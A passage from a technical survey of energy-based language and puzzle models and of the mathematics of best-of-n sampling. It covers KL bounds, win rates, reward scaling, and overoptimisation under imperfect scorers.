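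Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of energy. For one, they trained a bidirectional network to tell real text from the diffusion model's guesses, using noise-contrastive estimation. The other needs no new training, because it uses an existing left-to-right model $p_{\text{AR}}$:

$$E(x_0, x_t) = \log \mu(x_0 \mid x_t) - \log p_{\text{AR}}(x_0)$$

Substituting this into the corrected distribution cancels $\mu$ and leaves a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{AR}}$. The diffusion model then only proposes text, and the left-to-right model can score each complete proposal in one parallel pass.

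### Gains and costs of the correction

On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the diffusion model's perplexity was 23.8. The trained energy lowered it to 21.5 and the left-to-right energy to 20.5, while the left-to-right model alone had 17.6. Another version also reached 17.6, but this was almost guaranteed because it gives each masked token the left-to-right model's probability given the preceding text, and averaging over random masks gives back that model's own perplexity.

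Xu and colleagues also generated texts of 1,024 tokens and measured their perplexity under GPT-2. The table gives these perplexities, with entropy in brackets as a measure of how varied the text is.

| Steps | Diffusion model alone | With trained energy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 66.8 (7.9) | 61.7 (7.9) |
| 512 | 52.4 (7.8) | 42.5 (7.6) |
| 1,024 | 42.6 (7.6) | 25.5 (7.3) |
| 2,048 | 34.9 (7.5) | 17.7 (6.9) |

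The largest improvement, 49% at 2,048 steps, comes with a clear loss of variety, and repetitive text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. A better comparison is between the energy model at 512 steps and the plain model at 1,024, which have almost the same perplexity and the same entropy. The energy therefore halves the number of steps, but each corrected step takes longer, so the saving in time is smaller. The system needed about 13 seconds to match the left-to-right model's score of 35.7 when it made two guesses per step and applied the correction only during the first fifth of the process. The diffusion model alone needed about 17 seconds.

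Repairing independent guesses probably doesn't explain the whole gain. At 1,024 steps the model sets about one token per step, so neighbouring words seldom come from the same step, yet the improvement is larger than at 256 steps. With the left-to-right energy, the system is also supposed to match the left-to-right model's own samples, which have a perplexity of 35.7 and an entropy of 8.1, but it overshoots, reaching 17.9 and 6.9 at 2,048 steps. Choosing among a few guesses thousands of times apparently pushes the text towards whatever is easiest to predict. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense, either. One sample, in the style of a sports interview, includes the line "I was just born that way when I was there."

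Increasing the number of guesses to 16, the most that fit in memory, made little difference. The timing of the correction mattered more. Correcting only the first fifth of the process lowered perplexity at 1,024 steps from 42.6 to about 30, and correcting the rest helped comparatively little. Early in the process, the model has almost no surrounding text to constrain its guesses.

### Moving towards lower energy

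Resampling can only return something the diffusion model has already guessed. If the candidate is a list of continuous numbers, the energy's gradient also shows how to change it. The gradient points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so a small step the other way lowers it:

$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}_i} E(x, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If the energy is $(y-3)^2$ and $y$ starts at 0 with $\alpha = 0.25$, the next three values of $y$ are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.63. The steps shrink as $y$ approaches 3, where the gradient is zero.

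*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to assign an energy to a context and a candidate prediction. Words are discrete, so for text the candidate is a probability distribution over the next token, which can change gradually. The model starts from random noise and takes several gradient steps to lower the energy. It can repeat this from several starting points and keep the prediction with the lowest energy. It does this separately for each token, so the energy does not score a whole answer.

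Gladstone and colleagues train the network by running the descent, applying the ordinary next-token loss to the final prediction, and differentiating through the steps. They use no machine-written negative examples. The loss never compares the energies of two finished candidates, so a useful ranking can only be a by-product of training.

They tested refinement and selection on sequences of nested brackets, which differ greatly from the training text. Selection lowered perplexity by only 1.5 percentage points more than the best result from refinement alone. With random noise added to each step, extra gradient steps lowered perplexity by 7.2%, and extra steps with selection lowered it by 18.7%. Without the noise, extra steps lowered it by 17.2% alone and by 17.0% with selection. The noise makes the candidates varied enough for selection to help, but it also makes each of them worse.

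### Energy-Based Reasoners

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient descent to a whole answer. It builds on *looped* models, which pass a hidden state through the same few layers repeatedly so that a small network can carry out a long computation. Earlier looped models learn the update directly, but an Energy-Based Reasoner learns an energy $E(z; x)$ for the hidden state $z$ given the puzzle $x$, and each update is a gradient step on that energy, plus some noise. A simple output layer then reads the answer from the state.

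The same energy determines when the model stops and which answer it returns. The model stops when the length of the energy's gradient falls below a threshold, usually 0.2, or after a maximum number of steps. When run from several random starts, it returns the answer whose final state has the lowest energy. A flat point in the energy could still correspond to a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues add a *convergence loss* that trains the model so that its state settles when the answer is correct and keeps moving when it is wrong.

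The main test was Sudoku-Extreme, with 1,000 training puzzles, each rearranged in 1,000 ways, and 422,786 test puzzles. An answer counts only if all 81 cells are correct. The model has 1.8 million parameters and solved 99.4% of test puzzles with one candidate and 99.9% with five. The best earlier single-candidate result, 97.9%, came from a looped model without an energy function.

Chen and colleagues emphasise the comparison with EqR, another looped model, which reached 99.8% with 128 candidates. They estimate that EqR used 345 times as much computation as their own model, which reached 99.9% with eight candidates. Their model saves a factor of about 16 by using fewer candidates, 2 by using less computation per iteration and 10.8 by stopping early, which multiply to roughly 345. The estimate for EqR assumes that every candidate runs for the full 64 iterations, so part of the difference comes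 from letting only their model stop early.

### Refinement and selection on Sudoku

The next table gives the percentage of puzzles solved without early stopping. An iteration is 21 gradient steps.

| Candidates | 8 iterations | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| 3 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

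Running one candidate for 64 iterations takes the same computation as running eight candidates for eight iterations each. The single candidate solves 99.4% and the eight candidates 99.6%, a difference about as large as that between repeated training runs. On this test, refinement and selection are nearly interchangeable when the total number of iterations is fixed. With the stopping rule, refinement has the advantage, because candidates settle after 5.6 iterations on average and one candidate still solves 99.4%.

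Choosing by energy also came close to the oracle and worked better than choosing the candidate that had settled most completely. But the individual candidates were already so good that selection could improve little on them.

To see where that quality came from, Chen and colleagues changed one component at a time in a version that solved 98.96% with one candidate. Replacing the gradient step with a directly learned update reduced this to 60.05%, and choosing among five candidates raised it only to 76.59%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the energy, because the altered model kept settings designed for gradient descent and because TRM, an earlier and larger looped model with a learned update, solves 87.4%. Keeping the energy but removing the convergence loss reduced accuracy further, to 45.32%. Gradient descent on a learned energy is therefore not enough unless training also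 makes the model settle on correct answers.

Results on mazes were less impressive. A single candidate matched the labelled shortest path in 87.4% of cases, and the best of five did so in 88.3%. Other looped models reached about 87%. Many of the apparent errors were equally short paths, and counting those as correct raised the two figures to 94.1% and 94.8%. An earlier version of the energy added up a contribution from each cell. Cells on the path lowered the total, so a long detour could have lower energy than the shortest route, a fault also seen in other scorers. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every contribution to be positive.

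### Energies written from the rules

The energy does not have to be learned. Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-Guided Recursive Model*, left EqR unchanged, drew 128 candidates from it for each puzzle, and chose among them with an energy they had built from the puzzle's rules. For Sudoku, let $L(i,d)$ be the log probability that the model gives to digit $d$ in cell $i$. Leaving out a temperature setting, the energy is

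$$E = -\sum_{j} \log \sum_{m} \exp\Big(\sum_{i \in j} L(i, m_i)\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and $m$ over all the ways to fill one of them legally. The energy is low when the model puts most of its probability on legal arrangements. The mazes and the other logic puzzles have their own rules, plus penalties for faults such as a broken path.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved when each method chooses from the same candidates. "Halting score" is EqR's learned estimate of whether its answer is finished.

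| | One candidate | Majority vote | Halting score | Model's confidence | Rule-based energy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 89.3 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4 | 79.1 | 83.4 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Mazes | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The rule-based energy matches the oracle on all three, which is not very surprising because a candidate that obeys every rule of a puzzle with one solution is correct. Zhao and Tang acknowledge that they did not compare their energy with a plain rule checker. In a separate Sudoku experiment, using a model with a learned energy built into its architecture, choosing by that energy solved 76.9% of puzzles, the same share as choosing by the model's confidence. The rule-based energy's advantage in the table therefore probably comes from the rules it encodes.

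More refinement did not always help. The oracle solved 99.9% of mazes after 16 iterations but 99.3% after 64, because the longer run left fewer mazes with a correct candidate to select.

### From puzzles to ordinary text

Zhao and Tang also tested an energy-based transformer on ordinary web text, using a small model with 45 million parameters and eight candidate predictions. The first candidate had a perplexity of 44.19. Choosing by the model's energy lowered it by 0.02%, less than the 0.09% from averaging the candidates. Their own method lowered it by 1.74%, but that gain came from adding counts of which words followed similar phrases in the training data and earlier in the document, rather than from choosing among candidates.

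Gladstone and colleagues had reported much larger benefits, with choosing the best of five predictions improving results by 4–8% early in training and 10–14% later. They also found that extra computation at prediction time helps most on text unlike the training data, so the type of text may explain much of the difference. Zhao and Tang also selected a whole sequence of predictions by its total energy, instead of choosing separately for each token. Both studies measured the probability of the next word, so they do not show that a reader would prefer the resulting text.

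The largest energy-based models in this section, which Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call energy-based foundation models, have 1.03 billion parameters. For each token, the network takes a gradient step on the energy of a hidden state, then uses the new state to predict the token. The largest model averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary GPT-style model with the same number of layers, when both were trained on the same web text. The difference was small on seven other collections of text, at 1.35 bits per byte for the energy-based model and 1.37 for the GPT-style model.

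This is good evidence that the design can learn language, but weak evidence about whether energy is useful for choosing outputs. Pu and colleagues use only one gradient step per token and never use the energy to compare candidates. The extra pass through the network might help only because it adds computation, and the comparisons control for the amount of training text but not for computation. The paper leaves scoring longer blocks of text for future work.

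Puzzles are also easier to train on than open-ended writing would be. A Sudoku has a fixed number of cells and one right answer. When a puzzle has several solutions, Chen and colleagues train each attempt towards the nearest one. This raised accuracy from 72% to 100% on a puzzle that involves placing queens on an 8×8 board so that none can attack another. Listing only two solutions per training puzzle gave 91%. A request for an essay has no such list of acceptable answers. Gladstone and colleagues report that energy-based transformers struggle when many outputs are acceptable, probably because their training favours an energy function with a single low point.

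### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun has argued for energy-based models for two decades. In a 2006 tutorial, he and his colleagues defined inference as searching for the answer with the lowest energy given the input, which requires no partition function. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, extended the idea to planning, with a system that searches for actions whose predicted results have low energy. Such a system can search for longer on harder problems, whereas a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. On this view, best-of-n is a crude form of search, since it computes the energy of n outputs but doesn't use those energies to guide it to better ones.

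LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate in left-to-right generation, but his argument relies on two doubtful assumptions. It assumes that each token has an independent probability $e$ of making the answer wrong, and that later tokens cannot correct the error. An answer of $n$ tokens would then be correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, so at an error rate of 1%, only 0.7% of 500-token answers would be correct. Models that reason in writing can correct earlier mistakes, and they can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more. Gladstone and colleagues, who favour energy-based models, acknowledge that these reasoning models excel at mathematics and programming.

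The Sudoku results are the best evidence for LeCun's position, because the model uses one learned energy to improve an answer, decide when to stop and choose among attempts. The evidence that language models should work this way is weaker. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) redesigned a GPT so that each layer updates the tokens according to the gradient of an energy. They proved that these updates are gradient descent under certain conditions, but found that models meeting those conditions are not necessarily the best. Training is also computationally demanding, because it needs gradients of gradients. For this reason, Pu and colleagues could not readily split a model across several processors, so the memory of a single processor limited the model's size.

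In January 2026 LeCun became founding chair of the research board at Logical Intelligence, a company developing energy-based models. *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports the company's claim that its system, Kona 1.0, solves Sudoku faster and with less power than leading large language models. This would not be remarkable for a specialised system, since Chen and colleagues' Sudoku solver has only 1.8 million parameters.

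## The KL cost of best-of-n and how reward grows with n

Best-of-n is simple enough to analyse exactly because it leaves the base model unchanged and only selects which of its outputs to return. The number of candidates, n, almost completely determines how far selection shifts the output distribution from the base model's. The increase in score depends on n and the shape of the score distribution. Neither the shift nor the increase depends on how well the scorer measures quality, so predicting the change in quality requires a further assumption about how scores and quality are related.

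### The best-of-n distribution

Take a line from 0 to 1 and give each possible output a segment as long as its probability under the base model, with the lowest-scoring output at the left end and the highest-scoring at the right. Picking a random point on the line and returning the output whose segment contains it is the same as sampling from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this picture to derive the distribution of best-of-n. Drawing n outputs means picking n points, and the highest-scoring output is the one under the rightmost point. All n points fall to the left of position $u$ with probability $u^n$. If the segment for output $y$ runs from $a$ to $b$, best-of-n therefore returns $y$ with probability

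$$p_n(y) = b^n - a^n$$

One of their examples has three outputs with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns the worst with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.008, the middle one with probability $0.9^4 - 0.3^4$, or 0.648, and the best with probability 0.344.

A language model usually has so many possible outputs that every segment is tiny. Selection then multiplies the probability of an output at position $u$ by about $n u^{n-1}$, which is n at the top of the line and almost zero near the bottom. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, whose positions have density $n u^{n-1}$:

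$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\big[\log n + (n-1)\log u\big]\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under this density.

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,000 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 0.64 | 1.83 | 3.17 | 4.55 | 5.91 | 8.01 |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats (ln 2) of KL divergence and doubles the computation, so best-of-n is suited only to mild optimisation. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* estimates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates. On tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall.

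### Why the formula is only an upper bound

For several years, papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and that it can be far too high. Their counterexample is the earlier model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-8 returns the bad one only if all eight draws are bad, which has probability 1/256. The true divergence is

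$$\frac{255}{256}\log\frac{255/256}{1/2} + \frac{1}{256}\log\frac{1/256}{1/2} \approx 0.67$$

while the formula gives 1.20. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. Selection cannot do more than return the good output every time, and the base model already writes it half the time. More generally, if the highest-scoring output has base probability $p_{\text{top}}$, the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/p_{\text{top}})$.

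A proof in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, makes the reason clearer. The formula is exact for the position of the rightmost point on the line, but the system returns an output, and many positions can share one output. By the data-processing inequality, merging positions can lower a KL divergence but never raise it.

Tied scores also make the formula overstate the divergence, because they merge positions in the ranking. Suppose a scorer runs unit tests, the base model passes them one time in five, and the system picks at random among the programs that pass. With 16 candidates, the true divergence is 1.44 nats, but the formula gives 1.83, even if no program ever appears twice. The formula would also overstate the divergence for Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, whose scores often tied.

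When all scores are distinct, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most

$$2n(n-1)\sum_y p(y)^2$$

This is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws, so the formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $\delta$ of one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats at n = 64 but 2 nats at n = 1,000, where it is of little use. Once n is much larger than $1/p_{\text{top}}$, the error grows roughly as $\log(n\,p_{\text{top}})$.

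They also propose an estimator for real models. It needs only the base model's probability $\varepsilon$ for the output that best-of-n returned:

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The user runs best-of-n several times and averages the resulting estimates. The estimate is close to the usual formula when $n\varepsilon$ is small and close to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when $n\varepsilon$ is large. For the two-output model at n = 8, the estimate is 0.672 and the true value is 0.668. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

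The correction matters most for short answers. With Google's Gemma 9B and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the usual formula was already loose at about 20 candidates. When the best output is very rare, the estimator's results vary widely from run to run, depending on whether that output turns up. In one constructed case with five outputs, the best has a probability of one in 10,000. The true divergence levels off near 1.4 nats, then climbs towards 9.2 as n passes 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear.

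Since the old formula errs on the high side, earlier papers that used it made best-of-n look more costly in KL than it was.

### Win rate

The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that its selected output beats one fresh sample from the base model. Suppose the scorer that selected the output also judges the comparison. The n candidates and the fresh sample are n + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(n+1). The win rate is therefore n/(n+1), or 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64.

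Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is also an upper bound. Ties count as half a win, so the two-output model's win rate never exceeds 75%, however many candidates it draws. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the true win rate is at most $(n-1)\delta/2$ below the formula, which makes this formula much more robust than the one for KL.

Best-of-n selection would have a win rate of n/(n+1) under the selecting scorer even if that scorer gave every output an arbitrary but distinct number. A high win rate under the selecting scorer is therefore not evidence that the outputs are better, and such evidence has to come from a different judge.

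A system could also keep drawing until an output's score passes a fixed threshold. If a draw from the base model passes with probability $w$, this takes $1/w$ draws on average, gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ nats from the base model, and wins with probability $1 - w/2$. The threshold rule wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often for the same KL. With $w$ = 1/4, it averages four draws and wins 87.5% of the time, more than best-of-4, but its KL is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. If the threshold is lowered until the KL is also 0.64, the win rate falls to 74%, below that of best-of-4.

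### How fast the selected score grows

Win rates depend only on ranks, but the increase in score depends on how far apart the top scores are. If the scores of the base model's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the average gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws. The table gives this gain in standard deviations, alongside two simple expressions.

| n | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
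|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| √(2 KL) | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.67 | 2.69 | 3.44 |
| √(2 log n) | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 3.03 | 3.72 |

The expected maximum has no simple formula. The values up to n = 10 come from a University of Washington table. The value for 100 is half the expected range in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), and the value for 1,000 comes from an approximation in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. As n grows, the ratio of the expected maximum to √(2 log n) approaches one, but slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls that expression "hopelessly inaccurate" for small samples. Replacing log n with the KL divergence gives a much closer approximation.

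Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the reward by 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another 0.73. Doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 0.2.

Experimenters don't need a new set of draws for every n. With N scored samples, they can consider every subset of size n at once. If the samples are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the one with rank $i$ is the best of a random subset with probability

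$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting each sample's quality by this probability gives an estimate of the expected quality of best-of-n. In the invented example of four answers about steel ships, the scorer ranked them A, B, C, D, and their gold rewards were 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, A ranks highest in three, B in two and C in one, so the average gold reward for best-of-2 is 0.68. It is 0.675 for best-of-3 and 0.60 for best-of-4, compared with 0.55 for a single draw. The gold reward peaks at n = 2 because larger subsets are more likely to include A, which the scorer overrates. The estimates become noisier as n approaches N, since nearly all the subsets then share the same few top samples.

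### A limit on every method

The row for √(2 KL) in the table is a ceiling that no method can exceed when scores are Gaussian, whether it selects among outputs or retrains the model. The proof is short. For any distribution $q$ and any function $f$ of the output,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^f\big]$$

This follows from the earlier result on reward maximisation, with $f$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. The last term is then $\log Z$, which is the largest value that the average of $f$ minus the divergence can take.

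Now suppose that the scores have mean $\mu$ under the base model and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, in the sense that for every $t$

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Setting $f = t(r-\mu)$ for a positive $t$ and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mu \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it equals

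$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this argument in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, and Mroueh derives the same bound from related inequalities. The bound explains why several experiments found that the score rises with the square root of the KL divergence. If a method is already at the limit, doubling its average gain takes at least four times the divergence. For best-of-n, that means raising n to roughly its fourth power.

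The average selected score levels off sooner when scores have an upper limit. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this average is n/(n+1), so going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds less than 0.01. The square-root bound still holds, but it soon exceeds the whole range of possible scores.

Heavier tails allow faster growth. For scores whose upper tail lies between a Gaussian's and an exponential's, Mroueh's bound is

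$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} + c\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $c$ depends on how heavy the tail is. With exponentially distributed scores, every doubling of a large n adds about 0.69 standard deviations, and the gain at n = 1,000 is 6.5 instead of 3.2. Mroueh suggests choosing a base model with heavier-tailed rewards in order to raise the limit. That is good advice only if the unusually high scores reflect unusually good outputs. They might instead reflect large scoring errors.

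### From score to quality

The simplest model of an imperfect scorer assumes that score and quality are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

$$\text{quality} = \rho \times \text{score} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \times \text{noise}$$

where the noise is independent of the score. Selection looks only at the score, so the noise in the selected output still averages zero. The average gain in quality is therefore $\rho$ times the gain in score. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 candidates improve quality by 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.51. It would take nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect scorer achieves with 10, so improving the scorer is often worth more than adding candidates.

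In this model, a scorer recovers the same share of the oracle's gain, $\rho$, at every n. Landesberg's figures allow a rough check. The GPT-5 judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, so the model predicts that it would recover 27% of the oracle's gain, not far above the 21% it recovered. The judge's many ties may explain some of the difference.

The model also predicts that quality keeps rising with n, even though the top-scoring candidate is less and less likely to be the best one. This rules out overoptimisation, which does happen in practice. The assumption must therefore fail somewhere, most likely among the highest scores, which barely affect a correlation measured on ordinary outputs.

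Suppose a scorer scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs perfectly but gives the other one a 10, although its quality is average. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.95. The next table compares the quality the Gaussian model predicts with the quality selection would produce, both in standard deviations.

| Candidates | Predicted from the correlation | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
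| 100 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.19 |

With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the defect, and the scorer always ranks a defective candidate first. The Icelandic translation with a long passage of Chinese ranked first in much the same way.

A limit on the size of the errors would prevent this, but nobody can guarantee one for a trained reward model. Mroueh shows that if a score is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the true quality, the gain in quality can differ from the gain in score by at most $2\varepsilon$.

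Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, every response has an independent Gaussian quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scorer learns only from $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. A fraction $p$ of all responses is suitable for any one prompt. The data then involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them suitable, and the scorer knows nothing about the rest. For any method with a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

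$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Increasing the divergence beyond about $\log(pM)$ therefore has no guaranteed benefit, because the preference data contain no further information about which responses are best. They advise letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences, and used the proxies to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the best gold reward at any n followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 0.803, but one in $\log M$ reached 0.990, so for this proxy the results show steeply diminishing returns but don't establish the square root. The test is also stronger evidence for the shape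 of the law than for the mechanism, because in the model a comparison gives the scorer no information about other responses, whereas the real proxies had to generalise to responses they had never seen.

### Best-of-n and the exponentially tilted policy

The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the *exponentially tilted policy*, which is the base model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, renormalised. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that no other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model has as high an average score.

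For Gaussian scores, tilting moves the whole distribution upwards without changing its spread, and the gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The first two rows of the earlier table therefore compare best-of-n with tilting at equal KL. Best-of-n achieves 91% of the tilted policy's gain at n = 2 and 94% at n = 1,000.

Best-of-n is even closer to optimal when the aim is a high win rate instead of a high average score. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the best possible policy for this aim. It multiplies each output's probability by $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the output's position on the line from 0 to 1 and $c$ sets the strength. At the divergence of best-of-2, this policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%, which is the largest difference for any n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality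 of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing regret.

Best-of-n and the tilted policy can have similar average rewards but different output distributions. Yang and colleagues show that if a method has the same KL divergence from the base model as the tilted policy and an average reward lower by $\epsilon$, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. For Gaussian scores at n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.67 nats, while best-of-n's divergence from the base model is 5.91 nats. Best-of-n outputs have a narrow range of high scores, while the tilted policy's scores vary as much as the base model's.

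As outputs get longer, best-of-n with $n = e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ behaves more and more like the tilted policy. Yang and colleagues show this for a model that draws every token independently and a reward that is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and proves that the divergence between the two policies, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero. But n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token answer would need almost 500 million candidates, so the theorem has little bearing on best-of-16.

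Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two policies coincide exactly for finite n. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by

$$n u^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$$

which is an exponential tilt with $\log u$ in place of the score. The policies are therefore identical when the score is a constant plus a multiple of $\log u$. Such scores have a hard ceiling with many outputs just beneath it, and a long tail of bad outputs.

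The gap can be large when there are only a few possible outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. With ten candidates, best-of-n has a divergence of 1.23 nats and an average reward of 0.42. The tilted policy has an average reward of 0.53 at the same divergence, because best-of-n uses some of its divergence to make the mediocre second output more likely. Best-of-n comes close to the optimum only at about 50 candidates.

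Resampling with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ avoids this problem, since it approaches the tilted policy as n grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same paper proves that the tilted policy's divergence from the resampled distribution is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)$$

With $\beta$ = 0.5, ten candidates already bring this down to 0.14 nats. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the same guarantee would take about 40,000.

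However, training only approximates the tilted policy. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) describes a molecule generator trained to tilt towards a chosen property. At moderate settings, it produced about half the change that exact tilting would have. At stronger settings, best-of-n had a better trade-off between reward and KL, but took n times the compute.

Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-n and so avoid drawing n outputs every time. Training on the selected outputs alone barely improved on the base model. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst output in each set. The known distribution fixes how strongly the new model should prefer the best output to the worst. Relative to the base model, the log probability ratio between them should rise by an average of

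$$(n-1)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\Big)$$

which is 18.15 for n = 8. Models trained this way had high win rates and changed the length of responses less than other methods did.

### What KL measures, and what it leaves out

Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that a system keeps most of the base model's abilities, and suggest that their tighter bounds could help compliance teams show that a system has not drifted from a safe model. A very small divergence does support both uses, because it limits how much the frequency of any kind of output can change, but this limit soon becomes loose as the divergence grows. A bound by Mroueh implies that best-of-4 can change the frequency of some kind of output by up to 47 percentage points, and best-of-16 by up to 78, even though the KL divergence for best-of-16 is only 1.83 nats.

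The KL formula depends only on n, so a scorer that prefers helpful answers and one that prefers insults produce the same divergence at a given n, as long as neither has ties. The divergence measures how strongly a system has selected, not what it selected for. Beirami and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n with an adversarial scorer can be used to break a model's safety training.

For rare harms, n is more informative than KL, because best-of-n can only return a harmful output that appears among its n candidates. If one in 10,000 of the base model's answers is harmful, best-of-64 returns a harmful answer at most 0.64% of the time, even with a scorer that always prefers harmful answers. The divergence of best-of-64 is 3.17 nats, and a different method with the same divergence could raise that frequency to 42%.

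KL is also not very sensitive to lost variety. Best-of-16 returns an output from the lower half of the score distribution only when all 16 candidates come from that half, which has probability 1 in 65,536. If a scorer ranks all cautious answers, or all answers in an unusual dialect, in the lower half, best-of-16 almost never returns them. The divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the base model's outputs, is more sensitive to such losses. Under the same assumptions as the KL formula, it equals $n - 1 - \log n$, or 12.2 nats for n = 16.

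Measurements of KL divergence in trained models are unreliable because developers have to estimate it from a limited number of samples. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect. They consider it an advantage that best-of-n never optimises against such an estimate.

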